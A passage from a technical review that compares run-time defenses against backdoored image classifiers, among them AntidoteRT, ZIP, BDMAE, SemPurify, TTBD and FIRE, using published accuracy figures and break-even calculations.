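With 25% of the triggered samples, AntidoteRT did better than both competitors on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10, STRIP detected more triggered images at almost the same false positive rate. On MNIST, Neural Cleanse had a higher poisoned accuracy, but its repair lowered clean accuracy by more than 4 points, compared with 0.4 for AntidoteRT. (The text of the paper gives 86.83% as the poisoned accuracy of Neural Cleanse with the true trigger on MNIST. That seems to be a slip, because in the results table 86.83% is the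 share of clean images that it did not flag.)

The results on GTSRB are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. STRIP and the filter from Neural Cleanse had each detected over 98% of triggered GTSRB images in their developers' own tests, but here neither flagged a single image, clean or triggered. This is weak evidence that the two methods cannot detect this trigger, because their thresholds may have been badly placed and different ones could have given very different results.

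The comparison of repairs may also understate what Neural Cleanse can do. Usman and colleagues describe its repair as finding the neurons that respond most strongly to the trigger, which corresponds to pruning. But Wang and colleagues got their best results by unlearning, and a defender who knows the true trigger can make as many images for unlearning as they like.

Usman and colleagues mention NEO as the only other method they knew of that repairs individual images, and they did not test Februus or CleaNN. On GTSRB, Februus and CleaNN had poisoned accuracy one to three points higher than AntidoteRT's (for CleaNN, only with the small square). On CIFAR-10, Februus was far ahead, at about 90%, though the network in its tests was also more accurate on clean images. Neither Februus nor CleaNN needs triggered samples. The triggers and networks differed, so these numbers can't be used to rank the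 methods, but they make it doubtful that collecting triggered samples is worth the trouble for a small patch.

### What the false alarms cost

Triggered images may be very rare, in which case most alarms would be false even at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Suppose a vehicle reads a million road signs and one in 1,000 carries the trigger. At the rates measured on GTSRB with rules from 25% of the triggered samples, AntidoteRT would flag 954 of the 1,000 triggered signs and 4,995 of the 999,000 clean ones, so about 84% of its alarms would be false. With rules from 1% of the samples, it would flag 918 triggered signs and 2,797 clean ones, and about 75% of its alarms would be false.

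These alarms would be a serious nuisance in a system that refuses flagged images or passes them to a person. They do much less harm when the system masks a few pixels and classifies the image again. Clean accuracy on GTSRB was 96.29% before the defense and 96.32% after it, a difference too small to mean much. The mask covers a corner of the picture, which usually shows background rather than the sign.

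Some of the false alarms may also be useful, because the rules separate wrong answers from correct ones and so can match a clean image that the network has misclassified. If the CIFAR-10 network's errors were spread evenly over the ten labels, it would wrongly assign the target label, "horse", to about 1.8% of clean images, which is close to the false positive rate of 1.72%. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.31 points, so most of the clean images that AntidoteRT flagged either kept their correct label after masking or were already misclassified.

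The small losses still matter if attacks are rare. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, AntidoteRT would raise overall accuracy only if the share of incoming images carrying the trigger exceeded a threshold somewhere between 0.4% and 0.7%. If one image in 1,000 carried the trigger, AntidoteRT would slightly lower overall accuracy.

### The sunset trigger

The DFST attack gives the whole image a sunset style, and the pixels change differently in every image. Usman and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.70% and an attack success rate of 99.66%. AntidoteRT detected 88.26% of the triggered images, with a false positive rate of 2.81%. STRIP detected none of them, and Neural Cleanse detected 6.11%.

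AntidoteRT detected the sunset style slightly more often than the white square on the same data set, but poisoned accuracy after masking was 4.6%, compared with 62.25% for the square. The detection rules depend only on the neurons, where both triggers leave a recognizable pattern. Masking depends on where the trigger is in the image. The differential heatmap always has some highest-valued pixels, but with the sunset style, setting them to zero removes part of the picture and leaves the rest of the trigger in place.

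The attempt also reduced clean accuracy to 80.64%, so masking would raise overall accuracy only if nearly one in five incoming images carried the trigger.

Usman and colleagues then tried to guess the true label directly from the neurons. They trained a second decision tree with each triggered image assigned its true label, so that one rule for "cat" could cover both clean cats and cats with a sunset tint. When the first set of rules flags an image, AntidoteRT checks the second tree's rules in order of support and takes the label from the first one that matches. If none match, it picks a random label other than the target.

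This raised poisoned accuracy to 20.62% according to the paper's table, or 20.26% according to its text. Random guesses among the nine remaining labels would be right about 11% of the time. Because AntidoteRT guesses only for the images it flags, such guesses would bring poisoned accuracy to about 9.8%, assuming the network gets all the other triggered images wrong. The rules did about twice as well, but the label was still wrong for about four in five triggered images. Neural Cleanse, at 10.02%, did no better than guessing.

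The sunset style makes objects harder to recognize even without a backdoor. When Cheng and colleagues gave 200 such images to three CIFAR-10 networks before adding the backdoor, the networks classified only 55–61% of them correctly. This suggests a rough upper limit on the accuracy of any repair that leaves the style in the image, although a network whose training included correctly labeled sunset images might do better. Guessing from the rules reached about a third of this limit.

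It isn't clear whether the last dense layer lacks the necessary information or the decision tree fails to use it. The in-flight defense of Li, Xiang and colleagues also relied on latent representations, and it recovered the true class for at least 69.5% of CIFAR-10 images with the chessboard overlay. That defense uses the whole activation vector, while each rule in a decision tree tests only some neurons against fixed thresholds. The sunset style may also hide the true class more thoroughly than the chessboard, and nobody has compared the two methods on the same trigger.

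### Where the triggered samples would come from

Usman and colleagues acknowledge that AntidoteRT is limited by its need for triggered samples, which STRIP and Neural Cleanse don't require. Even fifty such images may be hard to get, because an attacker has every reason to hide the trigger until the attack. A defender would probably get them from the records of an earlier successful attack, or by having people label images that another detector had flagged. Either way, AntidoteRT does not protect against the first uses of the trigger.

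A defender who has the samples could also retrain the network on them with the true labels, as Chen, Carvalho and colleagues did with poisoned training samples. AntidoteRT makes most sense for someone who can read a network's activations but is not allowed to change its weights.

Later in 2022, the same four researchers published a revised version, *Rule-Based Runtime Mitigation Against Poison Attacks on Neural Networks*, at a conference on run-time verification. It describes the triggered samples as optional and presents label guessing as a full alternative to masking. The first version had tried label guessing only on the sunset trigger. In their 2025 account of Prophecy, Gopinath and colleagues mention label guessing as AntidoteRT's method of repair and omit masking.

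Making the triggered samples optional would remove the main obstacle to using AntidoteRT, if the rules still worked. With clean images alone, the decision tree can only learn rules for correct answers and ordinary mistakes. Rules for ordinary mistakes matched few new errors in the tests of Prophecy, and there is no particular reason to expect them to match a trigger. Rules for correct answers are more reliable, so a defender could instead flag any image that matches none of them. But even the good rule for the digit 5 failed to match 22% of new fives, so a defender would need several such rules for each class to avoid flagging many clean images. The differential heatmap also needs triggered images to locate the trigger.

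## ZIP and other diffusion methods: purifying every input without detection

AntidoteRT alters an image only when a rule matches, and the defender needs examples of the trigger to learn the rules. A defender who has no such examples and sees only the model's outputs can skip detection and alter every image before the model classifies it. This avoids missed detections but also alters every clean image.

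### Shrinking and padding

ShrinkPad requires the least computation of any defense of this kind. It shrinks the image, then pads it back to its original size, placing the shrunken image at a random position. A BadNets patch then has a different size and position from the one the network learned, so it may no longer activate the backdoor.

ShrinkPad's effectiveness depends on the amount of padding. *Mask and Restore* tested it against several patch triggers on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where doubling the padding from 28 to 56 pixels cut the attack success rate from 46.0% to 22.5% but also lowered clean accuracy from 80.0% to 77.2%. On CIFAR-10, doubling the padding lowered clean accuracy by 4 points and raised the attack success rate from 45.0% to 57.9%.

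An attacker who expects ShrinkPad can prepare for it. The PhysicalBA attack transforms triggered images during training, so the network learns to recognize the trigger at other sizes and positions.

### ZIP: blurring the image and restoring the detail

Blurring can destroy a trigger, but it also destroys detail that the classifier needs. *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced ZIP, which blurs the image and then uses a diffusion model to put plausible detail back. ZIP needs no access to the classifier's weights and no sample images, clean or triggered.

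A diffusion model learns to turn noise into pictures. Its developers add random noise to ordinary pictures in many small steps and train a network to predict that noise. After t steps, an original picture x₀ has become

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where ε is random noise and ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. When ᾱₜ is 0.25, for example, the result is 0.5·x₀ + 0.87·ε.

To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and works backward. At each step the network predicts the noise εₜ in the current picture and removes a little of it:

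xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · εₜ) + σₜ·ε,

where αₜ = ᾱₜ/ᾱₜ₋₁ and the last term adds a small amount of fresh noise. Left alone, this process produces an arbitrary picture, so ZIP adds a constraint that ties the result to the incoming image.

Let A be average pooling, which replaces each block of pixels with its mean, and let A† copy that mean back to every pixel in the block. Any image x is then the sum of a part that survives blurring and the detail that blurring removes:

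x = A†A·x + (I − A†A)·x.

A block of four pixels with the values 10, 20, 30 and 40 has a mean of 25. The surviving part is 25 for each pixel, and the detail is −15, −5, +5 and +15.

ZIP takes the surviving part from the incoming image and the detail from the diffusion model. If xᴬ is the pooled version of the incoming image, ZIP replaces the current picture at each step with

x̂ₜ = √ᾱₜ · A†xᴬ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · A†A·εₜ + (I − A†A)·xₜ.

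The first two terms together are the blurred image with the right amount of noise for step t. The third term is the detail the diffusion model has produced so far.

The blurred image also contains whatever remains of the trigger p. An exact formula would subtract √ᾱₜ·A†A·p, but the defender doesn't know p, so ZIP leaves this term out. The omission matters little in the early steps, when √ᾱₜ is close to zero. For the later steps, ZIP uses the weighted average

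x̃ₜ = (1 − w)·x̂ₜ + w·xₜ, with w = (ᾱₜ)^λ,

which loosens the constraint as the picture becomes clearer. The setting λ controls how soon this happens. ZIP then applies the ordinary backward step to x̃ₜ.

Shi and colleagues prove that, without this weighting, the final image is x₀ + A†A·p plus an error that consists only of fine detail. Any part of the trigger that blurring doesn't remove therefore remains in the image. For example, a trigger that adds +80, −80, −80 and +80 to the four pixels of a block disappears because the changes cancel out in the mean, but one that adds 80 to all four pixels passes through the blur unchanged. ZIP relies on triggers consisting mostly of fine detail, which Shi and colleagues consider true of most attacks. ZIP can also combine several transformations by averaging the x̂ₜ from each, and Shi and colleagues used both blurring and conversion to grayscale on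 CIFAR-10.

### What ZIP recovered

Shi and colleagues tested ZIP against BadNets, Blended and PhysicalBA on three data sets, including Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows averages over the three attacks. Poisoned accuracy starts above zero partly because some test images already belong to the target class.

| Data set and defense | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Poisoned accuracy |
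|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 82.62% | 99.56% | 10.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad | 68.23% | 34.04% | 40.57% |
| CIFAR-10, blur only | 51.98% | 8.64% | 48.25% |
| CIFAR-10, ZIP | 77.23% | 5.87% | 72.47% |
| GTSRB, none | 96.65% | 99.96% | 5.73% |
| GTSRB, ShrinkPad | 84.17% | 38.78% | 46.98% |
| GTSRB, blur only | 93.55% | 7.98% | 86.52% |
| GTSRB, ZIP | 95.79% | 7.10% | 90.74% |
| Imagenette, none | 87.27% | 89.11% | 19.82% |
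| Imagenette, ShrinkPad | 78.50% | 42.00% | 39.96% |
| Imagenette, blur only | 81.75% | 42.75% | 60.13% |
| Imagenette, ZIP | 84.24% | 8.94% | 82.96% |

On CIFAR-10, blurring alone disabled the trigger almost as often as ZIP did, but it left poisoned accuracy 24 points lower. The diffusion model mainly made the blurred images recognizable again. It helped much less on GTSRB, probably because traffic signs have bold shapes that survive a blur.

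ShrinkPad's effectiveness varied widely between attacks, which its averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, it reduced BadNets' success rate to 9.34%, but PhysicalBA still worked on 90.50% of images. ZIP reduced PhysicalBA's success rate to 4.33%. ZIP's weakest result was against Blended on CIFAR-10, where poisoned accuracy reached only 57.98% and clean accuracy fell by almost 8 points.

Under the break-even condition derived earlier, ZIP raises overall accuracy only if triggered images make up more than about 1.0% of the stream on GTSRB, 4.6% on Imagenette and 8.0% on CIFAR-10. These thresholds may be too low. *Lite-BD* (2026), a defense based on image transformations that need little compute, tested ZIP as a baseline on CIFAR-10 and found that the BadNets attack still succeeded on every image after purification.

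### More blur, less trigger and less image

Shi and colleagues varied the width of the blocks that ZIP averages on Imagenette.

| Block width | BadNets: clean accuracy | BadNets: attack success | BadNets: poisoned accuracy | Blended: clean accuracy | Blended: attack success | Blended: poisoned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 84.05% | 7.55% | 83.97% | 84.05% | 26.11% | 63.46% |
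| 4 pixels | 82.77% | 7.15% | 82.39% | 81.42% | 8.35% | 78.36% |
| 8 pixels | 72.38% | 13.41% | 72.50% | 71.03% | 7.69% | 67.13% |

Against Blended, widening the blocks from 2 to 4 pixels removed most of the remaining trigger effect and raised poisoned accuracy by 15 points. Widening them from 4 to 8 pixels hardly reduced attack success but destroyed so much of the image that poisoned accuracy fell by 11 points. A defender who considered only attack success would still have chosen the widest blocks.

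The best block width depends on the attack, which the defender doesn't know. ZIP's main results on Imagenette use 2-pixel blocks against BadNets and 4-pixel blocks against the other two attacks. Using 4 pixels throughout would have lowered the averages by only about half a point, so picking the width for each attack did not distort the comparison much. Choosing the wrong transformation can matter far more. With grayscale conversion instead of blurring, the Blended attack succeeded on 99.40% of images.

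Shi and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about ZIP and poisons the training data with purified triggered images, so that the network learns to react to the traces purification leaves behind. The original BadNets trigger then worked on 24.00% of unpurified CIFAR-10 images but on 79.89% of purified ones, so the defense activated the backdoor. Shi and colleagues advise defenders to vary the transformation. Blurring without grayscale conversion reduced attack success to 18.47%, but grayscale conversion without blurring left it at 73.52%.

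### BDMAE: refilling only the suspicious patches

ZIP rebuilds the detail of the whole picture even if the trigger covers only a few pixels. *Mask and Restore* argues that a diffusion model can get these details wrong, especially when the images differ from those it was trained on, and that such errors matter most for tasks like face recognition. Its method, BDMAE, tries to find the trigger and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

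BDMAE uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of images. It divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and can restore the content even when 75% of the patches are hidden. A defender can therefore cover most of the image at once, whereas NEO covers one small square at a time.

The defender hides random sets of patches, fills them in with the autoencoder and classifies the resulting images. Each patch gets two scores. The first measures how much the refilled patch differs from the original, since the autoencoder is unlikely to reproduce a hidden trigger. The second counts how often the label changed when the patch was hidden. The first score works better for large, complex triggers and the second for small ones.

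Both scores are noisy after the initial 25 restorations, so BDMAE refines them over ten rounds. In each round it hides a group of suspicious patches, favoring neighbors because most triggers are continuous. If the label changes, it raises the scores of the hidden patches by 0.05 and lowers those of the other suspicious patches by the same amount. If the label stays the same, it does the opposite. BDMAE then averages the two scores and, for each of several thresholds, refills the patches that score above it. It raises the thresholds if they would select more than a quarter of the image.

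BDMAE needs only predicted labels and no sample images. The table below shows its results against patch triggers with the larger of two autoencoders. The last column uses the same break-even condition as before.

| Data set | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Poisoned accuracy after | Break-even share of triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 91.1% | 0.7% |
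| GTSRB | 98.5% | 98.4% | 96.0% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5% | 83.9% | 83.7% | 7.0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0% | 72.6% | 76.1% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3% | 69.5% | 73.9% | 14.8% |

BDMAE barely reduced clean accuracy on the small images but lowered it by up to 12.8 points on the large ones. The loss was about the same for networks without a backdoor, so it comes from the refilling itself. On the two largest sets, triggered images were classified correctly more often after purification than clean ones, as happened with traffic signs under Februus, probably for the same reason.

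BDMAE assumes that the trigger is local. It coped fairly well with the Input-Aware attack, whose triggers change from image to image but cover only part of each one, reaching a poisoned accuracy of about 80% on CIFAR-10. It has no local trigger to find when an attack overlays a pattern on the whole image, as Blended does. In tests by Shi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, BDMAE reduced the success rate of BadNets to 1.12%, compared with 5.53% for ZIP, but Blended still succeeded on 99.88% of images.

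### SampDetox and BDFirewall: different treatment for different triggers

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes SampDetox, which treats faint overlays and visible patches differently. It first adds light noise to the whole image to drown out faint triggers, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. To locate visible triggers, it uses structural similarity, a measure that compares small areas of two images. It then adds much stronger noise to the suspicious areas and denoises the image again. The strong noise erases the original content, so the diffusion model fills in those areas based on their surroundings.

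*BDFirewall* (2025) extends the idea to three kinds of trigger, treating highly visible ones first, then less visible ones and finally almost invisible ones, with a different method for each. It attributes ZIP's failures to applying the same treatment to every trigger. Unlike ZIP, BDMAE and SampDetox, however, BDFirewall needs some clean images to set its detection thresholds.

### SemPurify: restoring the image from a description

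*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) again treats the whole image but gives the diffusion model more information about what the picture shows. An image-tagging model called RAM first produces a list of tags for the incoming image and an embedding, a set of numbers that describes the content in finer detail. SemPurify then blurs the image, and a text-to-image diffusion model rebuilds it, using the blurred image for the layout and the tags and embedding for the content.

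The description comes from an image that may carry a trigger, so it must not pass the trigger on. If the defender can trust whoever trained RAM, then RAM has no backdoor and has not learned to link the trigger with the target label. In one example, a patch made the classifier label a church as a dog. RAM's tags for that image still included "church", "clock" and "spire", and two new ones unrelated to dogs.

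The diffusion network learns to predict the noise ε in a compressed version zₜ of the picture by minimizing the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, x⁺, Sₑ, Sₜ)‖²,

where ε_θ is the network's prediction, x⁺ is the blurred image, Sₑ the embedding and Sₜ the tags. Yu, Meerza and colleagues used an existing restoration model and did not train it on any images from their tests.

They compared SemPurify with five other defenses. One was *DataElixir* (2023), which uses diffusion to clean poisoned training sets but can also purify images at run time. The attacks were BadNets, PhysicalBA, WaNet and two versions of Blended, one that overlays random noise and one that overlays a cartoon picture. Each table cell lists clean accuracy, attack success and poisoned accuracy, in that order, averaged over the five attacks.

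| Defense | CIFAR-10 (%) | GTSRB (%) | Imagenette (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.55 / 99.89 / 10.08 | 98.10 / 99.77 / 5.90 | 86.04 / 89.92 / 18.82 |
| ShrinkPad | 65.30 / 21.86 / 43.48 | 51.44 / 8.45 / 44.69 | 77.78 / 20.29 / 58.53 |
| BDMAE | 88.27 / 40.32 / 45.92 | 97.34 / 26.23 / 65.74 | 80.66 / 35.66 / 44.79 |
| ZIP | 75.66 / 2.73 / 71.71 | 81.30 / 6.77 / 75.29 | 81.25 / 6.61 / 78.79 |
| DataElixir | 88.57 / 1.32 / 68.94 | 94.83 / 13.62 / 34.34 | 86.25 / 34.37 / 55.73 |
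| SampDetox | 78.13 / 0.90 / 74.45 | 51.94 / 5.27 / 46.98 | 85.65 / 29.44 / 59.05 |
| SemPurify | 86.29 / 1.19 / 85.00 | 90.81 / 2.35 / 85.76 | 83.71 / 3.18 / 82.57 |

(The paper's own averages for clean accuracy without a defense include a network that has no backdoor. The table leaves it out.)

SemPurify had the highest poisoned accuracy on all three data sets, although its lead over ZIP on Imagenette was less than 4 points. Its Imagenette result against WaNet is uncertain because the main comparison gives a poisoned accuracy of 82.34%, while a later test of the same configuration gives 76.91%. With the lower figure, SemPurify's average would still be the highest, at 81.49%.

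Low attack success often came with poor repair. Against BadNets on GTSRB, DataElixir reduced attack success to 2.49%, but the network classified only 41.73% of the purified signs correctly.

Yu, Meerza and colleagues also tested the tags and the embedding separately. Against BadNets on Imagenette, tags alone cut attack success to 0.16%, but poisoned accuracy was only 69.22%, because the diffusion model can generate a different church from the same list of words. With the embedding alone, attack success was 1.07% and poisoned accuracy was 83.36%, and adding the tags made no real difference. Combining the two helped most against the cartoon overlay, raising poisoned accuracy from 72.58% with the embedding alone to 77.65%.

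A purified image can closely resemble the original and still trigger the backdoor. BDMAE scored best on most measures of similarity because it leaves most of the image unchanged. Against WaNet, its output was almost identical to its input, with a structural similarity of 0.99, but on CIFAR-10 the warp still triggered the backdoor in 57.27% of purified images.

When the classifier was CLIP, the four defenses that use diffusion performed much more similarly. On Caltech101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, their poisoned accuracy ranged from 90.70% for ZIP to 91.30% for SemPurify, while BDMAE reached 57.97%.

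### What clean images pay, and the return of detection

The next table, based on the averages above, shows how common triggered images would have to be before each defense raised overall accuracy. The last column gives the time Yu, Meerza and colleagues measured for one 256 × 256 image on an A100, a data-center graphics card.

| Defense | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
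| ShrinkPad | 42% | 55% | 17% | 0.005 |
| BDMAE | 3.4% | 1.3% | 17% | 0.21 |
| ZIP | 18% | 19% | 7.4% | 1.04 |
| DataElixir | 1.6% | 10% | No loss | 15.29 |
| SampDetox | 15% | 53% | 1.0% | 12.21 |
| SemPurify | 4.2% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 0.51 |

On GTSRB, SemPurify's poisoned accuracy was 20 points higher than BDMAE's, but BDMAE would start to reduce total errors at a much lower attack rate because it barely changed the clean signs. If a vehicle read a million signs and one in 1,000 carried a trigger, SemPurify would correct about 800 of the triggered signs and cause about 73,000 additional errors on clean ones.

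SemPurify's half-second delay is also a problem in a moving vehicle. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 meters in that time, and its onboard processor would probably be slower than an A100. SemPurify used 5.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 1.6 for ZIP.

Several of these methods use detection again to limit such drawbacks. BDMAE and SampDetox look for suspicious areas within the image, and BDFirewall checks for each kind of trigger. DataElixir does not purify images that its detector labels as clean, which explains its high clean accuracy. However, any triggered images that the detector misses are also left unpurified. Against Blended on Imagenette, DataElixir lost no clean accuracy, but the attack still succeeded on 96.66% of images.

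Shi and colleagues suggest putting a detector such as SCALE-UP in front of ZIP when images arrive one at a time, and report that this makes the defense 39 times faster. If the speedup comes only from sending fewer images to ZIP, the detector sent it at most 2.6% of them. But in tests by Hou and colleagues, SCALE-UP flagged about a third of clean CIFAR-10 images, which would limit the speedup to about threefold.

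With a more precise detector, SemPurify could raise overall accuracy on GTSRB. If one sign in 1,000 had a trigger and the detector caught 90% of those, accuracy would rise as long as the detector wrongly flagged fewer than about 1% of clean signs.

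## TTBD and FIRE: using flagged inputs to repair the network's computation

Putting a detector in front of ZIP reduces the number of images to purify, but ZIP still purifies each one independently. TTBD and FIRE learn from the flagged images, which are real examples of the attacker's trigger. They collect these images during operation and don't need their true labels, unlike AntidoteRT, which needs labeled triggered images before deployment. TTBD uses the flagged images to find and remove the neurons that carry the backdoor, which permanently changes the network. FIRE doesn't change the weights and instead corrects the network's activations for each flagged image.

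### TTBD: finding triggered images in a mixed batch

*Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2024) introduced Test-Time Backdoor Defense (TTBD). The defender starts with a batch of incoming images, typically 100, of which perhaps ten carry a trigger. The method requires no clean images, but the defender must be able to read the network's activations and remove neurons.

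TTBD can use TeCo to find the triggered images, but TeCo did no better than guessing on VGG19, a common convolutional network. Guan and colleagues therefore developed another detector, detection during pruning (DDP). For each image in the batch, DDP temporarily removes neurons that respond strongly to that image but matter little to the batch as a whole, stopping before the network's accuracy falls too far. The pruned network then classifies the whole batch again, and the image's score is the share of the batch whose predicted label changes.

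If the image contains a trigger, the removed neurons probably include some that carry the backdoor, so the other triggered images are no longer assigned the target label either. Suppose a batch has 90 clean images and 10 triggered ones. Pruning based on a clean image might change eight clean predictions, for a score of 0.08, while pruning based on a triggered image might change eight clean predictions and nine triggered ones, for a score of 0.17.

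In this batch, the triggered images can add at most 0.10 to the score. If only one image in 100 had a trigger, it could add just 0.01, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

The defender treats the six images with the highest DDP scores as triggered, or the top ten when using TeCo. Because this rule has no threshold, it selects images even from a batch without any triggers.

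### Choosing which neurons to remove

The next step is to find the neurons responsible for the backdoor. Removing neurons one at a time and measuring the attack success rate can miss them, because if neurons A and B can each activate the target label alone, removing just one has no effect.

Guan and colleagues use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's result among its members. The defender removes neurons one by one in a random order and records how much each removal changes a performance measure V. Let Sᵢ be the set of neurons still in the network after the removal of neuron i. The Shapley value of neuron i is the average of

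V(Sᵢ ∪ {i}) − V(Sᵢ)

over all possible orders. In the example, attack success stays at 100% after the first removal and falls to zero after the second. Each neuron is second in half the orders, so A and B both have a Shapley value of 50 percentage points.

A network has too many neurons to try every removal order, so the defender averages over about 40 random ones. The defender also stops partway through an order once V falls below a threshold, because later removals make little difference.

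TTBD calculates two Shapley values for each neuron. The first measures the neuron's contribution to the attack, using the images the detector selected. These images have no true labels, so V is the share of them that keep the label the original network predicted. Pruning by the first Shapley value alone would damage accuracy, because the selection is small and may include clean images.

The second measures the neuron's importance to accuracy on the whole batch, again treating the original predictions as correct. The defender averages the absolute changes in V so gains and losses don't cancel out. TTBD removes neurons that contribute a lot to the attack but little to accuracy. The accuracy measure is slightly contaminated because it counts the target label as correct for the triggered images in the batch.

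### How well TTBD removed the backdoor

The table shows average results for batches of 100 images, ten of them triggered. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success. The results for CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small images) and DenseNet161 come from Guan and colleagues' appendix.

| Data set and network | Attacks | Before (%) | TTBD with TeCo (%) | TTBD with DDP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
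| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | 7 | 92.31 / 88.18 | 89.35 / 1.55 | 89.67 / 2.32 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 7 | 89.88 / 85.40 | 87.45 / 65.59 | 87.57 / 2.64 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet161 | 5 | 83.65 / 88.28 | 77.06 / 30.98 | 80.00 / 3.53 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet18 | 5 | 67.83 / 91.51 | 64.63 / 13.86 | 65.18 / 1.88 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreActResNet18 | 6 | 54.31 / 99.01 | 50.96 / 2.12 | 50.12 / 2.11 |

The DDP version worked against patches, overlays, warps and triggers that change from image to image. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, it reduced attack success further than two earlier pruning methods, even though those methods had 5% of the clean training data. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, left attack success at 66.09%. Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced it to 12.65% but lost more clean accuracy than TTBD.

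Real triggered images were also more useful than reconstructed triggers. Guan and colleagues compared TTBD with their earlier method, Shapley Pruning, which reconstructs the trigger. Shapley Pruning reduced attack success to 2.44% against BadNets and 1.70% against WaNet, but left it above 89% against Blended and two other attacks. TTBD with DDP reduced attack success to below 3% against all five attacks.

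The method depends on both its stages. When Guan and colleagues replaced the detector's selection with random images from the batch, attack success on CIFAR-10 still averaged 65.23%, and clean accuracy fell by 8.6 points. When they kept the detector but chose neurons by activation instead of Shapley value, attack success averaged 16.37% and was 51.53% for BadNets.

TTBD doesn't need a perfect detector. On VGG19, it reduced attack success to 2.79% even when only five of the 100 images were triggered. If the defender still selected six images, at least one was clean.

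### The cost of changing the network permanently

Like a repair made before deployment, TTBD's pruning affects every later prediction. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, the DDP version lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. Triggered images would have to make up more than about 2.9% of the stream for the repair to raise overall accuracy, even if the original network misclassified all of them and the repaired one classified them as accurately as clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, the threshold would be 7.7%.

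The trade-off is worse when attackers use the trigger sparingly. Guan and colleagues tested a stream in which about 1% of images were triggered and some batches contained none. The defender combined 20 batches and used both detectors. TTBD lowered average attack success from 88.18% to 5.70%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.31% to 84.50%. By the same calculation, this repair would raise overall accuracy only if at least 8.5% of images were triggered, so it made the classifier less accurate on the kind of stream it was meant for. It could still be worthwhile if errors on triggered images were far more harmful than errors on clean ones.

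A mistaken repair could also badly damage a network. All these tests used networks with a backdoor, but a defender can't be sure that a deployed network has one. On a batch without triggers, TTBD would still select images and use them to choose neurons. The 8.6-point loss with randomly selected images suggests how much damage this might do.

Guan and colleagues report attack success but not poisoned accuracy, so it isn't clear how often TTBD recovers the true label.

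Average clean accuracy can also hide damage to individual classes. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) repaired a CIFAR-100 network with D3, a method that moves the weights away from their backdoored values. Average clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points and attack success fell to 0.05%, but one class lost between 24 and 26 points, depending on the run. With 100 equally large classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.25 points, which gains in other classes can fully offset. Song and colleagues did not test TTBD, but its average clean accuracy could hide the same kind of damage. For example, a traffic-sign classifier could keep a high average accuracy after repair but become much worse at recognizing stop signs.

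A low attack success rate doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) found that other patterns can still activate a backdoor after a repair has disabled the original trigger. The paper recommends defenses that target the backdoor's direction in the latent representation, which is the approach FIRE takes.

### FIRE: treating the trigger as a shift

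Ahlers and colleagues developed FIRE (Feature-space Inference-time REpair) for systems that must return a label for every image. They assume that a detector such as SCALE-UP has already flagged the incoming images. The defender can read and alter activations and has a small set of clean images, but can't change the weights.

Let h(x) be the latent representation of image x at some layer, and x′ the same image with a trigger. The trigger shifts the representation by

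b = h(x′) − h(x).

FIRE relies on this shift being nearly the same for every image in at least one layer. The defender can then subtract the average shift from the representation of a triggered image and let the remaining layers process the result.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and adding the trigger changes its activations from (2, 5) to (6, 4) for a cat image and from (4, 1) to (8, 2) for a truck image. The average shift is (4, 0). If a triggered dog image produces (7, 6), the defender can subtract this shift without knowing what the image shows. The result, (3, 6), should be close to what the dog image would produce without the trigger.

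Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested the same idea on transformers, which divide an image into patches and keep a separate vector for each. They calculated the average shift from pairs of clean and triggered images. Subtracting it from all the vectors at one layer raised poisoned accuracy from 2.1% to 53.8% on average over 33 models. This supports FIRE's basic assumption, although the recovery was far from complete. They used the shift to study the backdoor and did not try to optimize the repair.

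They got better results by editing the weights. If r is the direction of the shift, scaled to length 1, replacing a weight matrix W with

W − r·rᵀ·W

prevents it from producing any output along r. Doing this throughout the network raised poisoned accuracy to 64.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8 points. It probably worked better than subtraction because later layers could no longer add the trigger's contribution back in. Like TTBD, however, this edit changes the network permanently.

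### The best layer depends on the attack

To find out at which layer subtraction works best, Ahlers and colleagues first gave FIRE 100 pairs of clean and triggered images made with the attacker's real trigger. They tested seven attacks in three settings: PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 on GTSRB, and the deeper PreActResNet34 on CIFAR-10. Layer 0 is the output of the first convolution, and layers 1 to 4 are the outputs of the four blocks that follow. The table shows poisoned accuracy for four of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18.

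| Attack | Clean accuracy | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.84% | 91.12% | 91.66% | 91.63% | 91.33% | 78.64% |
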